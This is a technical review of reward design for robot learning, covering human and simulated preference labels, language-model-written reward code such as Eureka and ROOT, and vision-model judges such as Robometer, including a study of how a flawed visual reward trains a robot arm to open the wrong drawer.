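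Kim and colleagues (a different team from the one behind *Preference Transformer*) propose PREC for exoskeletons and similar devices, where the method has to handle many users at once. Each user marks a few clips as good or bad. PREC assigns users to a small number of groups, then repeatedly fits one reward to each group's labels and moves each user to the group whose reward best explains their labels. This gives a manufacturer a handful of policies to validate instead of one per customer. Each user also has a small influence on the other groups' rewards, so that a group with few members does not overfit to them.

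The tests used four simulated robots and added artificial errors to the labels at several intensities. PREC grouped users more accurately than the methods it was compared with, and its policies served users better overall than a single shared policy or separate policies for each user. Kim and colleagues cite B-Pref as evidence that human labels are noisy, but its error rates are assumptions about people, and citing it this way can make them look like measurements. Real exoskeleton wearers might also not fall into a few groups, and a small set of policies would then suit many of them poorly.

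### When one reward both labels and grades

Most of these experiments use the same reward to label behaviour and to evaluate the policy. This fairly tests whether an algorithm can recover a reward from comparisons. An algorithm that fails when every label is correct is unlikely to work with people, so the test can rule out bad methods without human labels. It cannot detect anything missing from the reward, because the labels and the evaluation both leave it out.

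Suppose the hidden reward measures only forward speed, and a robot can either drag one leg at 1.5 m/s or walk normally at 1.2 m/s. A simulated teacher labels the faster gait as better, so a robot trained on its labels learns to drag its leg and scores 100%. If people prefer the normal walk, a robot trained on their labels learns to walk normally and scores 80%. Human labels would then appear 20% worse on the benchmark, even though they taught the robot the gait people wanted.

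The comparisons between human and computed labels are open to this objection because most of the policies were graded with the benchmarks' own rewards. In *Preference Transformer*, labellers were told to mark the two-legged robot down for slipping or walking on one leg, but its grade depended on forward speed, effort and staying upright. The robot's scores barely changed with human labels, so the two standards probably conflicted little in that task. In the maze, they mostly agree because a robot on its back does not reach the goal.

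An evaluation is more convincing when its measure does not come directly from the reward. Yuan and colleagues measured how often a simulated car reached its destination in three traffic situations. On average, policies succeeded 71% of the time when trained on crowd labels, 63% when trained on computed labels, and 70% when trained directly on the hand-written reward. That reward had eight parts and had been revised several times. The averages come from three training runs. The measure was not fully independent, because reaching the destination was one of the reward's eight parts.

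The most direct check is in *AlignDiff*, where Dong and colleagues compared computed and human labels on the same method in two ways. When the network that had learned to rate the qualities did the grading, computed labels scored higher, averaging 0.525 against 0.465 for human labels. When 424 people put the videos in order, human labels did better, with 85% correct against 74% for computed labels. The first comparison is weaker, since each version was apparently graded by a network trained on its own kind of label, and computed labels are easier to predict because they contain no noise.

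The human test covered only qualities that a program can measure, and the advantage was largest for Walker, at 94% against 70%. One possible reason is in the instructions for stride length. They defined it as the greatest distance between the feet, but workers were also meant to mark a robot down if it was falling, shaking or standing unsteadily. A formula that measured only the distance would give a high score to a robot doing the splits.

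## Reward code written by language models

A reward function is usually a short piece of code, which large language models are good at writing. Since 2023, researchers have used them to write reward functions directly from a description of the task, which saves human experts much of the usual trial and error. Methods differ mainly in how they choose the best of the resulting functions.

### How Eureka searches for a reward

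Most later work builds on a method called Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, tested with the language model GPT-4. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a short task description, such as "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible", and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the robot senses. It does not see any existing reward.
2. It writes 16 candidate reward functions. Some of them crash, but at least one ran on the first attempt in every task.
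3. Each working candidate trains its own policy with PPO.
4. A fitness function scores the policies, and the program keeps the reward that produced the best one.
5. The program lists the value of every reward term at intervals during training, alongside the fitness score. GPT-4 reads this summary and writes 16 revised versions of the best reward.

Eureka goes through five rounds of this from each of five fresh starts, so it can try up to 400 rewards per task.

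One of the humanoid rewards that GPT-4 revised had a speed term, exp(v), and a posture term, exp(h), where v is forward speed and h is torso height. According to the summary, the speed term rose from about 1 to over 200 during training, while the posture term stayed at about 3.3. GPT-4 concluded that posture was having little effect. It changed the speed term to exp(v/5), so that running at 5.3 m/s earned about 2.9 points instead of 200. It also rescaled the posture term and added a penalty on effort. The fitness score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

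GPT-4 added posture and effort to these rewards even though neither was in the task description, so the rewards partly reflect whatever the model has learned about how running should look.

When Ma and colleagues removed the summary of reward terms and gave GPT-4 only the fitness scores, its average result on nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

### Who wrote the fitness score

The fitness functions came with the benchmarks, so the benchmark designers had already defined success. For the humanoid, fitness is the distance it moves forward. For a robot arm at a cabinet, it is whether the door is open far enough. In 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands, it is whether the hands succeeded, and none of these scores measures how the motion looks.

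Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. They report that its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. On the normalised scale, a policy trained on the fitness score alone scores 0 and a policy trained on the expert's reward scores 1. They capped each task's score at 3 before averaging because a few results were extreme, including a score of 12 for one reward on the cabinet task.

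The 83% seems to include ties, because elsewhere the paper reports that Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks from one benchmark and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, or 24 of 29 (83%). Eureka also chose among hundreds of candidates using the same score on which it was later judged, while each expert had one fixed reward. However, the PPO settings favoured the experts, because the benchmark's makers had tuned them for the expert rewards.

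The fitness scores are themselves proxies, and some are crude. In one task, two hands have to pour water from a kettle into a bucket. The fitness function checks only whether the spout is within 5 cm of the bucket, so a robot could score 100% without pouring anything. Starting from the expert's reward for this task, Eureka raised the success rate from 11% to 91% in one revision, but that rate measures only how often the spout came close enough to the bucket.

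### Comments from a person

Because a phrase like "running in a stable gait" is hard to turn into a fitness function, Ma and colleagues also tried replacing the fitness score with a person's comments. GPT-4 wrote one reward function at a time for the humanoid, and the person watched the resulting behavior and described what was wrong in everyday language.

At one point the robot alternated its legs properly but kept its torso very low, which the person called a "duck walk". GPT-4 increased the reward for an upright torso and penalised a low one. The robot then hopped forward on one foot. GPT-4's next version discouraged hopping but left out the penalty on a low torso, and the person had to ask GPT-4 to restore it.

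Twenty students who were not involved in the research then compared videos of the final policy, trained with comments, and the best policy from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the policy trained with comments, although it ran slightly slower and would have ranked lower on Eureka's usual fitness score. This is encouraging, but all 20 students judged the same pair of videos.

### Mistakes in the generated code

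The rewards from that experiment contain a mistake that no one pointed out in the comments. GPT-4 included a penalty for having both feet off the ground, which checks whether entries 54 and 55 in the list of sensor readings are zero. The simulator's code shows that those entries hold the forces at two of the joints, while the force sensor readings are in entries 75 to 86. The penalty would therefore have applied only when a joint force was exactly zero. A person watching the video could see the robot hopping, but could not see that the penalty for jumping used the wrong entries.

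The search can even select a faulty reward. One of Eureka's rewards for turning an object in a robot hand compares orientations as quaternions, which are sets of four numbers. Two opposite sets describe the same orientation, but a correctly turned object earns a rotation reward of 1.65 with one set and only 1 with the other, the same as an object facing 180° the wrong way. According to a comment in the code, the value used to calculate this reward lies between 0 and 1, but it can be negative.

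This reward still scored 1.45 on the scale where the expert's reward scores 1. It correlated negatively with the expert's reward, and Ma and colleagues present it as an example of Eureka finding principles that may run counter to human intuition. The coding error could explain part of the negative correlation. Selecting rewards by their results is convenient because nobody has to understand the winning code, but that lack of understanding becomes a problem when the robot meets a situation the tests did not cover.

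### Choosing from videos

*In-Context Preference Learning* (ICPL; Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar loop that needs no fitness score. A person watches videos of six policies, each trained on a different reward, and picks the best and the worst. The language model receives the code for both rewards, along with the values of their terms, and writes six new rewards. After five rounds, the person chooses among the five winners.

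The team counts this as 49 comparisons. In each of five rounds, finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons and finding the worst of the rest takes four, for a total of 45. The final choice takes another four.

In the main experiments, however, a program rather than a person chose the best and worst policies by their task scores, so it was another simulated teacher. The tasks were nine of those used to test Eureka. Although the language model never saw the scores, the results were close to Eureka's: 12.0 against 10.9 for making the four-legged Ant run, and 9.2 against 9.1 for the humanoid. PEBBLE, which learns its reward from labels alone, reached only 8.5 and 6.2 with 15,000 labels.

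Yu and colleagues conclude that their method cuts human effort by a factor of at least 30. Most of that saving seems to come from the language model's pretraining. Without human feedback, the best of the 30 rewards the model wrote per attempt scored 9.4 for Ant and 8.3 for the humanoid, both higher than PEBBLE's scores.

A smaller study used real people. Five volunteers made the choices for five of the tasks, with these results:

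| Task | No feedback | Program chose | People chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant running | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid running | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Turning an object, Shadow hand | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Turning an object, Allegro hand | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |
| Drone hovering (0 is best) | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |

On four of the five tasks, people's choices helped less than the program's. For Ant, people's choices produced two thirds as much improvement over no feedback as the program's did, but for the humanoid they produced less than a tenth as much. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and the two sets of experiments used different language models, GPT-4 with the program and GPT-4o with people. Grading by task score also favours the program's choices, and the same objection applies to the earlier comparisons of human and computed labels.

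The more informative test was making a humanoid "jump like a real human", a task without a score. The language model's rewards often trained the robot to raise one leg, push off with the other, and lower the raised leg to stay in the air longer. A score for leaving the ground would have favoured this technique, but in the first round the volunteer picked a robot that tried to jump with both legs and never left the floor. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot bent both legs and lowered its upper body before taking off.

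Seventeen of 20 other people preferred this jump to the best one produced without feedback, which a volunteer had also chosen. Again, everyone compared the same two videos. But the volunteer's first choice shows that a person can recognise when a failed attempt is promising, which the main experiments could not show.

People have to wait several hours between rounds while the new policies train. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoids some of this training by first checking a revised reward on recorded attempts. If the reward does not score successful attempts above failed ones often enough, the language model revises it again. This check needs no human labels, but it does not distinguish a clumsy success from a graceful one.

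### When success is too coarse a signal

The Reward Design Agent is meant to correct that. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026; not the B-Pref team) argues that success rates and totals for each reward term give too little information about what a robot did. In its example, a humanoid has to walk up to a package, stand behind it, and push it to a target while keeping contact. A humanoid trained with Eureka's reward threw the package instead. The package reached the target, so the success rate gave no reason to change the reward.

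The Reward Design Agent replaces the success rate with a review of the video. GPT-5 splits the instruction into roughly five to ten subtasks and writes reward functions with terms for each subtask. After training, GPT-5 examines images from three attempts per policy, along with the reward values, and scores each subtask 1, 0.5 or 0 with a written reason. The program keeps the reward function with the highest average score, and GPT-5 uses the written reasons to revise the subtasks and the code.

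In one round, the humanoid pushed the package by leaning its torso against it. The existing reward averaged the contact scores of the two hands. GPT-5 detected the leaning and multiplied the reward for forward movement by the lower of the two scores. If the left hand scores 0.8 and the right 0, the average is 0.4 but the lower score is 0, so pushing with one hand no longer earns any reward for forward movement.

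Lee and colleagues compared the methods on 12 tabletop and four humanoid tasks, using GPT-5 for Eureka as well. A rating of 1 means the behaviour followed the instruction fully.

| Source of reward | Tabletop rating | Tabletop success | Humanoid rating | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.68 | 74% | 0.25 | 8% |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 87% | 0.47 | slightly above 42% |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 90% | 0.70 | 42% |

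The two automated methods performed similarly on the short tabletop tasks. On the humanoid tasks, the new method followed instructions much better but succeeded slightly less often. On the package task, the robot was delivering the package every time within two rounds, but its rating was then only 0.30 and took several more rounds to reach 0.68.

The video review accounts for most of the gain. In a test on two tasks, adding it raised the average rating from 0.35 to 0.82. Adding the subtasks then raised the rating only to 0.84, but the success rate rose from 83% to 100%.

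GPT-4.1, another AI model, gave all of these ratings by scoring the videos from 1 to 5. According to the paper, the scores were then divided by 5, which makes 0.2 the lowest possible value, yet the paper reports 0.08 for the experts' reward on the package task. The actual scale must have been different, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the exact values.

Human preferences enter this method mainly through the instructions. The humanoid benchmark came without any, so the researchers wrote them, including a requirement to stay in contact with the package. They also told GPT-5 to look for unnatural behaviour, such as crawling, but left what else counted as unnatural up to the model.

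The method still performs poorly when one stage of a task interferes with the next. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from trying to throw it. The robot arm that held on to its brick instead of stacking it had a similar problem. The search also takes 240 to 360 hours of GPU time for a single humanoid task.

### Asking for a particular gait

In the package task, the instruction specifies both a measurable goal and how the robot should move. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) made the style of movement itself the goal. The requests included a trot, a pace and a canter for a Unitree Go2, and a crab-like sideways crawl and a spider-like creep for the simulated Ant.

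Eureka gives the language model only the latest winning reward, so the model cannot return to an older idea after a bad revision. ROOT keeps every attempt in a tree, including the failures, along with its code, its measurements and a second AI model's written critique of its video. In three separate roles, the language model then proposes a change to any earlier reward in the tree, looks for flaws in the proposal, and turns the discussion into a plan.

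The memory of past attempts made a large difference. On the crab crawl, the spider creep and the canter, the full system scored an average of 51% for matching the requested pattern of steps. It scored 11% without the memory, and 2% without both the memory and the video critiques.

Sadikoglu and colleagues also showed people pairs of videos for these three behaviours and asked which matched the description better. Excluding ties, people preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of the pairs. This is a modest result because the comparison pools several competing methods, including Eureka, which had matched the requested steps less than 2% of the time on all three behaviours.

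People's preferences also differed from the step measurements on the crab crawl. ROOT scored 48% and Text2Reward, an earlier method in which a language model writes reward code from a task description, scored 65%, but people preferred ROOT to the combined competitors. The measurement mainly covers the timing of the feet, while the requested motion also included a low, stable body.

Three AI models that wrote none of the rewards rated videos of the behaviour, giving ROOT an average of 4.14 out of 5 and the next best method 3.56. They rated some of the competing methods too highly. One attempted trot received 3.94 but scored 0% on a measure combining survival, speed, footfall timing and smoothness.

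ROOT's trot also worked on a physical Go2. Over seven or eight trials per controller, it kept a steadier rhythm than either the manufacturer's controller or a policy trained on a hand-written reward. The manufacturer's controller came closer to landing diagonal legs at the same moment.

The researchers did more than request a trot. For the trot and the pace, they required in their prompt that the reward include terms for trunk orientation, trunk height, the time the feet spend in the air, gait timing and the sideways spacing of the feet. The language model could write the rest of the reward, but the researchers had already decided much of what a good gait involves.

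### Rules from a model, numbers from experts

Language models often have to guess the numbers in a reward, such as how far a robot's trunk may tilt. In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion*, Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026) instead asked GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 to write rules without these numbers. The models wrote them in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how measurements change over time. For example, a rule might state that the trunk's tilt stays below an unspecified limit throughout the last few time steps.

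A program sets each rule's limit from the range of values in recorded expert trajectories, 50 for each of three speed ranges. It then discards any rule that the experts break more than half the time, which removes rules that sound sensible but do not fit good walking.

Each remaining rule produces a score based on the worst moment in the window:

score = smallest value of (limit − |tilt|) over the last H steps

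If the limit is 10° and the trunk tilts by 4°, 6° and then 9°, the margins are 6°, 4° and 1°, and the score is the smallest of these, 1. A single tilt of 12° would make the score −2 for as long as it stayed in the window. Steady steps can't offset one large tilt, as they might in an ordinary weighted sum. The reward combines such scores for safety, speed tracking and gait.

Taste therefore influences the reward through both the experts and the prompt. The experts matter because a robot may tilt about as much as they did. In one version of the prompt, the researchers specified a walking trot up to 0.7 m/s, a trot up to 1.7 m/s, and at higher speeds a bound, in which the front feet land together and then the hind feet. They based these speeds on how animals change gait.

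Atasever and colleagues trained a simulated quadruped called Barkour and counted an attempt as successful if its average speed was within 15% of the command. When they prescribed no gait, robots trained with rules from GPT-5.5 and robots trained with a reward that GPT-5.5 wrote directly as code both scored 100% at every speed from 0.3 to 2.1 m/s. But both used a bound-like gait at all speeds. At 0.3 m/s, they moved their legs rapidly and bobbed up and down, which the researchers call "visibly unnatural".

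The ranking changed when the researchers prescribed the gaits. Qwen's rules succeeded at every speed and produced the right gait at high speeds, but not at several lower ones. GPT-5.5's rules matched the slower gaits better but failed the speed test at 1.9 m/s and above. The robot trained on directly written code fell in every attempt at those speeds. Rules that the researchers had written by hand for an earlier project gave the most consistent results.

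## Language and vision models as judges of robot behaviour

When a language model writes reward code, it does so before each training run starts, and the code can only use quantities that the simulator reports. An AI model can also replace the person who watches two attempts and picks the better one. The model reads a log of the robot's movements or watches a video, and its choices become preference labels or its score becomes the reward directly. Nobody has to write a formula for good behaviour, but somebody still has to tell the model what to look for.

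### Judging a walk from a table of numbers

Jian, Wei and colleagues, in *LAPP*, gave a language model numbers instead of video, because they found that models such as GPT-4o were slow, expensive and poor at following fine detail in video. The model reads the logs of two clips, which list such things as the commanded speed, the actual speed, the trunk height and which feet touch the ground. It then names the better clip overall. A reward network learns from these labels, on the assumption that 15% of the answers are random. The robot trains on

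r = β × learned reward + hand-written reward

with β set to 1 for every task except a backflip, where it is 50. The language model's preferences therefore supplement an ordinary reward. With this combination a quadruped learned to do a backflip, which hand-written rewards alone had not achieved.

MAPL, the method of Chen and colleagues, leaves out the hand-written part. They argue that a single overall verdict makes the language model weigh several qualities at once, which it does badly. MAPL asks three separate questions about each pair of clips: which one follows the speed command better, which is more stable, and which is smoother. GPT-5-mini sees six moments from each clip and answers each question several times, and the majority answer becomes the label. A scoring network with a separate output for each quality then learns from the labels through the Bradley-Terry formula. On flat ground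 and hills, the overall score of a state is

σ = 1.5 × tracking score + 1.0 × stability score + 0.1 × smoothness score

and the reward is the change in that score from one time step to the next:

r = σ(current state) − σ(previous state)

This looks like the potential-based shaping of Ng and colleagues, but without the discount factor γ. The omission matters. With γ in the formula and no other reward, every policy would earn the same total and the robot would learn nothing. Without it, the return in a task that never ends is

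G = −σ(start) + (1 − γ) × (σ₁ + γσ₂ + γ²σ₃ + …)

At the γ of 0.99 that Chen and colleagues used, this is 1% of what the robot would earn if the score itself were the reward, minus a constant. The best policy is the same either way, but using the score directly slowed training and made the final policies worse on all four terrains. One possible reason is that comparisons don't determine the scores' zero point. If the network's scores are all negative, a robot rewarded with them at every step can improve its total by falling over and ending the episode. Taking differences cancels the zero point and removes this incentive.

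The tests used a simulated Unitree Go2 on flat ground, hills, stairs and scattered obstacles, with five training runs per method and 500 labelled pairs of clips. MAPL matched or beat the expert-written locomotion reward on every terrain. Reward code that a language model wrote from the same prompts levelled off at a lower score. LAPP did not produce a useful policy, but Chen and colleagues had removed the hand-written reward it normally builds on. The tests therefore show that LAPP's learned reward alone could not train the robot to walk, but they do not compare MAPL with LAPP as designed.

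Asking about each quality separately seems to help. On 100 pairs of clips, the language model's overall verdict agreed with the expert reward 63% of the time, or 68% with LAPP's prompt. With a separate prompt for each quality, it agreed with the matching part of the expert reward 88% of the time on tracking, 76% on stability and 98% on smoothness. Smoothness was easier to judge because the log already contained the total change in the robot's actions, so the model mostly had to pick the smaller number. These results also cast doubt on LAPP's assumption that 15% of answers are random. About half of random answers would be right by luck, so only 7.5% of all answers would be wrong, but LAPP's prompt disagreed with the expert reward on 32% of pairs.

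### What the prompts already decide

Chen and colleagues describe their criteria as generic language that needs little expertise, but the full prompts are more specific. They give the right trunk height as 0.34 m and call for a trot when the speeds are otherwise close. They make walking speed count three times as much as turning speed, and they rank a clip without stumbles above one with clear stumbles, even if the first is slightly rougher. One line instructs the model to slightly prefer a very small speed error to perfect tracking, presumably by mistake. Chen and colleagues also set the weights by hand, raising the weight on smoothness from 0.1 to 0.25 for stairs and obstacles.

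An engineer who writes in English that a Go2 should trot with its trunk at 0.34 m has already made many of the decisions in a weighted-sum reward. English may well be an easier way to write them down. Fewer of the preferences then come from the language model than the term "learning from AI feedback" suggests.

The main measure of success was the usual speed term, exp(−error²/0.25), taken from the expert reward and scaled by terrain difficulty. MAPL also kept the trunk closer to its target height and more level than the expert reward did, but the stability prompt specified both goals. The experiments are decent evidence that a language model can turn an engineer's description into a working reward. Because nobody watched the robots and said which walk they liked, the experiments provide very little evidence about what anyone other than the engineer would prefer.

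### A feeding robot that takes comments

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked people this question in *PrefCLM*. Their method uses ten copies of GPT-4o, each of which writes its own code for scoring a clip. Unlike an ordinary reward, the code scores a whole clip at once, so it can take into account whether a movement stayed smooth throughout. The method uses the scores only to decide which of two clips is better.

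The ten pieces of code often produce conflicting scores, and a program combines them using Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for merging uncertain evidence. If one piece of code scores clip A at 60 and clip B at 40, the program converts the scores into a belief of 0.46 that A is better and 0.30 that B is better, with 0.24 left undecided. If another piece of code gives the same scores, the program multiplies the beliefs together, discards the combinations that contradict each other and rescales the rest. The belief in A rises to 0.59. A piece of code that scores the two clips far apart therefore affects the result more than one that scores them almost equally, whereas a simple vote would count both the same.

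Ten university staff and students, with an average age of 24.5, tried the method on a physical Jaco arm that brought a spoon to their mouths. The arm started with a policy trained in simulation on *Assistive Gym*'s feeding reward, including its penalties for force, speed and spillage. Each participant described how they wanted to be fed, and GPT-4o wrote scoring code based on the description. After about two hours of further training, participants tried the robot and commented on it, for example that the spoon took too direct a path and should follow a more natural curve. Three times, the language models revised their code in response and relabelled the old clips, and training resumed.

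Participants then tried the starting policy, the PrefCLM policy and a policy produced by a similar process with a single language model. They had three turns with each, in random order, without knowing which was which. They were most satisfied with the PrefCLM policy and found it more personalised than the single-model one. Both policies that used their comments beat the starting policy.

This is some of the better evidence in the field, because people judged a physical robot that was doing something to them. It supports the suspicion that a fixed list of costs leaves out things a person can mention in one sentence. However, the comparison with the starting policy is not quite fair, because that policy had only half as much training as the other two. The participants were also young and did not need help with eating.

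One example of the generated code, for the feeding task, sets the greatest acceptable force at 5 newtons, half the limit in *Assistive Gym*. Its penalty stops growing at that point, so a push of 50 newtons gets the same penalty as one of 5.

### Scoring a video against an instruction

All of these judges depend on measurements such as the position of a mouth or the speed of a trunk, but many robots outside the laboratory have only a camera and an instruction. A visual reward model takes a video and an instruction such as "open the drawer" and scores how well the robot followed it.

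Training a model to judge robot behaviour requires examples of failure, but collections of robot videos contain mostly successful demonstrations. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created failures from these successes by keeping the video and changing the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot, or a partly successful attempt to put the pepper on a shelf. They also cut videos short. Using these examples and some real failures, they trained a model to score attempts from 1 (no progress) to 5 (every requirement met).

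On 2,831 test videos whose scores a person had checked, the larger RoboReward model was off by 0.67 points on average. That was the best result of 22 models, narrowly ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.69, although the general-purpose models in the comparison date from 2025 and newer ones may do better. The team then used the scores as rewards on a physical arm, with 20 test attempts per condition:

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
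|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| A person marking success | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The human judge was still better, but RoboReward closed much of the gap without anyone watching the training. In simulation, more accurate reward models tended to train better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of scored videos is a good guide to how useful it will be in training.

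*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) learns from failed attempts that nobody has scored. Progress is easy to label in a successful demonstration, because the robot can be assumed to be halfway through the task halfway through the video. It is harder to label in a failed attempt, where it may go up and down. But a success is better than a failure at the same task, so pairing the two videos gives a preference label without any scoring. The model is trained jointly to predict how far the task has progressed in each frame, whether it is complete, and which of two videos shows the task done better. Its training data include over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, as well as videos played backwards to imitate a robot undoing its work. When a video does not match the instruction, the model is trained to predict zero progress.

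The comparisons improved how well the final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, a version trained on progress alone reached 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

Used as the reward on a physical arm, Robometer improved a general-purpose policy from 20% to 85% success on a single-stage task in at most 45 minutes. RoboReward brought the same policy to 55%. Liang and colleagues traced the gap to RoboReward often giving the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object. The training system then ended the attempt as a success and reinforced the mistake.

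### Opening the wrong drawer

Robometer has the same fault. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found it in *CriticHack* by training policies on visual rewards while using the simulator's records to track what the robot actually did.

The instruction was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The robot used a diffusion policy, which refines random noise into a short sequence of movements. The reward was the probability of success that Robometer estimated from eight images of each attempt. For comparison, other runs used the simulator's exact measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened.

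Training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer openings by 10.9. Both rose in all five training runs. Without further training, the researchers then tested policies from three training runs per reward on a physical arm, with 40 attempts each.

| Reward | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, physical | Wrong drawer, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
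| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

On the physical arm, Robometer nearly tripled the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer, while the true completion signal left it almost unchanged. The difference between the two is 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so its direction is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. The simulated result, from eight runs per reward, is more certain. There, Robometer led to 8.3 percentage points more wrong-drawer openings than true completion, give or take 3.3 points.

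A person asked to reward the robot for opening the middle drawer would probably not make this mistake, but an engineer who followed the usual advice would have had no warning of it.

### Why the usual checks passed

Engineers normally check that a reward model separates successes from failures and that the robot succeeds more often during training. The success rate did rise, so the reward model passed the second check.

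Researchers often measure how well a judge separates successes from failures with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, but it was only 0.539 when successes were compared with wrong-drawer openings alone.

The overall figure is a weighted average over the kinds of failure. Of 424 failures, 72 were wrong-drawer openings and 352 were something else, usually an attempt that got nowhere. Robometer told successes from this other group with an AUROC of 0.914, so

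(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

The overall figure mostly reflects the common, easy failures, so it can be high even when the judge scores the rare, difficult ones badly. It would still have been 0.76 if every wrong-drawer opening had outscored every success.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether Robometer scored attempts according to the instruction. They rescored stored attempts with the instruction changed to "open the top drawer". Attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher on average (0.75) than attempts that opened the top one (0.60). When they changed the instruction to picking up a cup, every group scored below 0.02. Robometer could evidently detect that the robot was opening a drawer, but not whether it was the drawer named in the instruction.

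Robometer's training probably explains this. It learned from videos paired with the wrong instruction, but the video and instruction came from different tasks in a huge collection. A model can reject most of these pairs by recognising the action, for example by noticing that the robot is pouring water instead of opening a drawer. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

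### Which outcomes training makes more common

Wrong-drawer openings scored slightly below successes on average, at 0.61 against 0.64, yet training made both more common. To see why, consider a standard model of training that rewards high scores but penalises moving away from the starting policy. Let qᵢ be the share of attempts that end in outcome i before training, pᵢ the share afterwards and rᵢ the outcome's score. Training then maximises

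Σ pᵢrᵢ − β Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the new behaviour departs from the old. A large β keeps the policy close to the original.

At the best solution, moving a little probability from one outcome to another cannot raise the total. This requires rᵢ − β ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) to be the same for every outcome. Solving for pᵢ gives

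pᵢ = qᵢ × exp(rᵢ/β) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting policy's attempts. An outcome becomes more common exactly when its own exp(rᵢ/β) is above that average. If β is large, exp(x) is close to 1 + x, and the condition becomes simply that the outcome's score is above the average score.

The table shows this calculation with rounded figures from the drawer task and an illustrative β of 0.5. The calculation assumes that all attempts with the same outcome have the same score.

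| Outcome | Share before | Score | exp(score/0.5) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 29% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 48% |

Both kinds of drawer opening score far above the average of 0.32, so both become more common as attempts that achieve nothing become rarer. Whether successes outscore wrong-drawer openings hardly matters at this stage, because neither is mainly replacing the other. This is consistent with the records of individual attempts in runs from a different starting policy, where 302 attempts that had failed in other ways became successes after training on Robometer and 189 became wrong-drawer openings.

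With stronger optimisation, the result depends on the highest scores. Luo and colleagues saw this in a simpler set-up where the policy only chose among 24 fixed noise patterns. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, while wrong-drawer openings rose from 8 to 54. An engineer would notice such a large drop in successes, but the milder failure is harder to catch.

The formula can only change how often the starting policy's existing behaviours occur, whereas real training also creates new ones. When the researchers applied it to the scores of all 512 starting attempts, it predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer openings by 7.2. The measured rises over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2, so the formula correctly predicted the direction of both changes but underestimated the increase in wrong-drawer openings.

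### Predicting the failure before training

The researchers had worked out the drawer explanation after seeing the results, so they needed to test it on a new task. They chose one in which a robot has to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube of nearly the same red beside it.

Here the starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position. A robot that reaches for one position more often must reach for the other less often, so stacking the decoy competes with stacking the target. The rule therefore compares those two scores instead of using the overall average. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube was there. With the target in the first position, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55. The researchers therefore predicted that training would increase decoy stacks in that arrangement, but not if the two cubes swapped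 places. They also predicted no increase if the target stayed in the first position but training alternated between the near-red decoy and a blue one, because Robometer scored the blue decoy low enough that the combined scores favoured the target's position.

All three predictions held. Decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the arrangement flagged in advance and fell from 18% to zero in both of the others, where success reached 88% and 84%. Training on true success eliminated decoy stacks in the flagged arrangement too, so the reward caused the rise.

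The same comparison can serve as a check before training. An engineer runs the starting policy, labels what happened in each attempt, and looks at whether any bad outcome scores higher than the outcomes it competes with. This took 120 to 512 attempts in the experiments, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. The check was right in all nine studies, and in seven of them the researchers had made the prediction beforehand. It also works on real video, where Robometer gave the physical arm's wrong-drawer openings an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 over all attempts by the starting policy.

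Using the check takes some judgement. With the cubes swapped, decoy stacks still averaged 0.52, well above the overall average of 0.34, so an engineer who applied the drawer version of the rule would have predicted an increase that did not happen. Working out which outcomes compete with each other requires a close look at how the starting policy behaves. Someone also has to think of the bad outcome in advance, because the check would have flagged nothing if the researchers had recorded every wrong-drawer opening simply as a failure.

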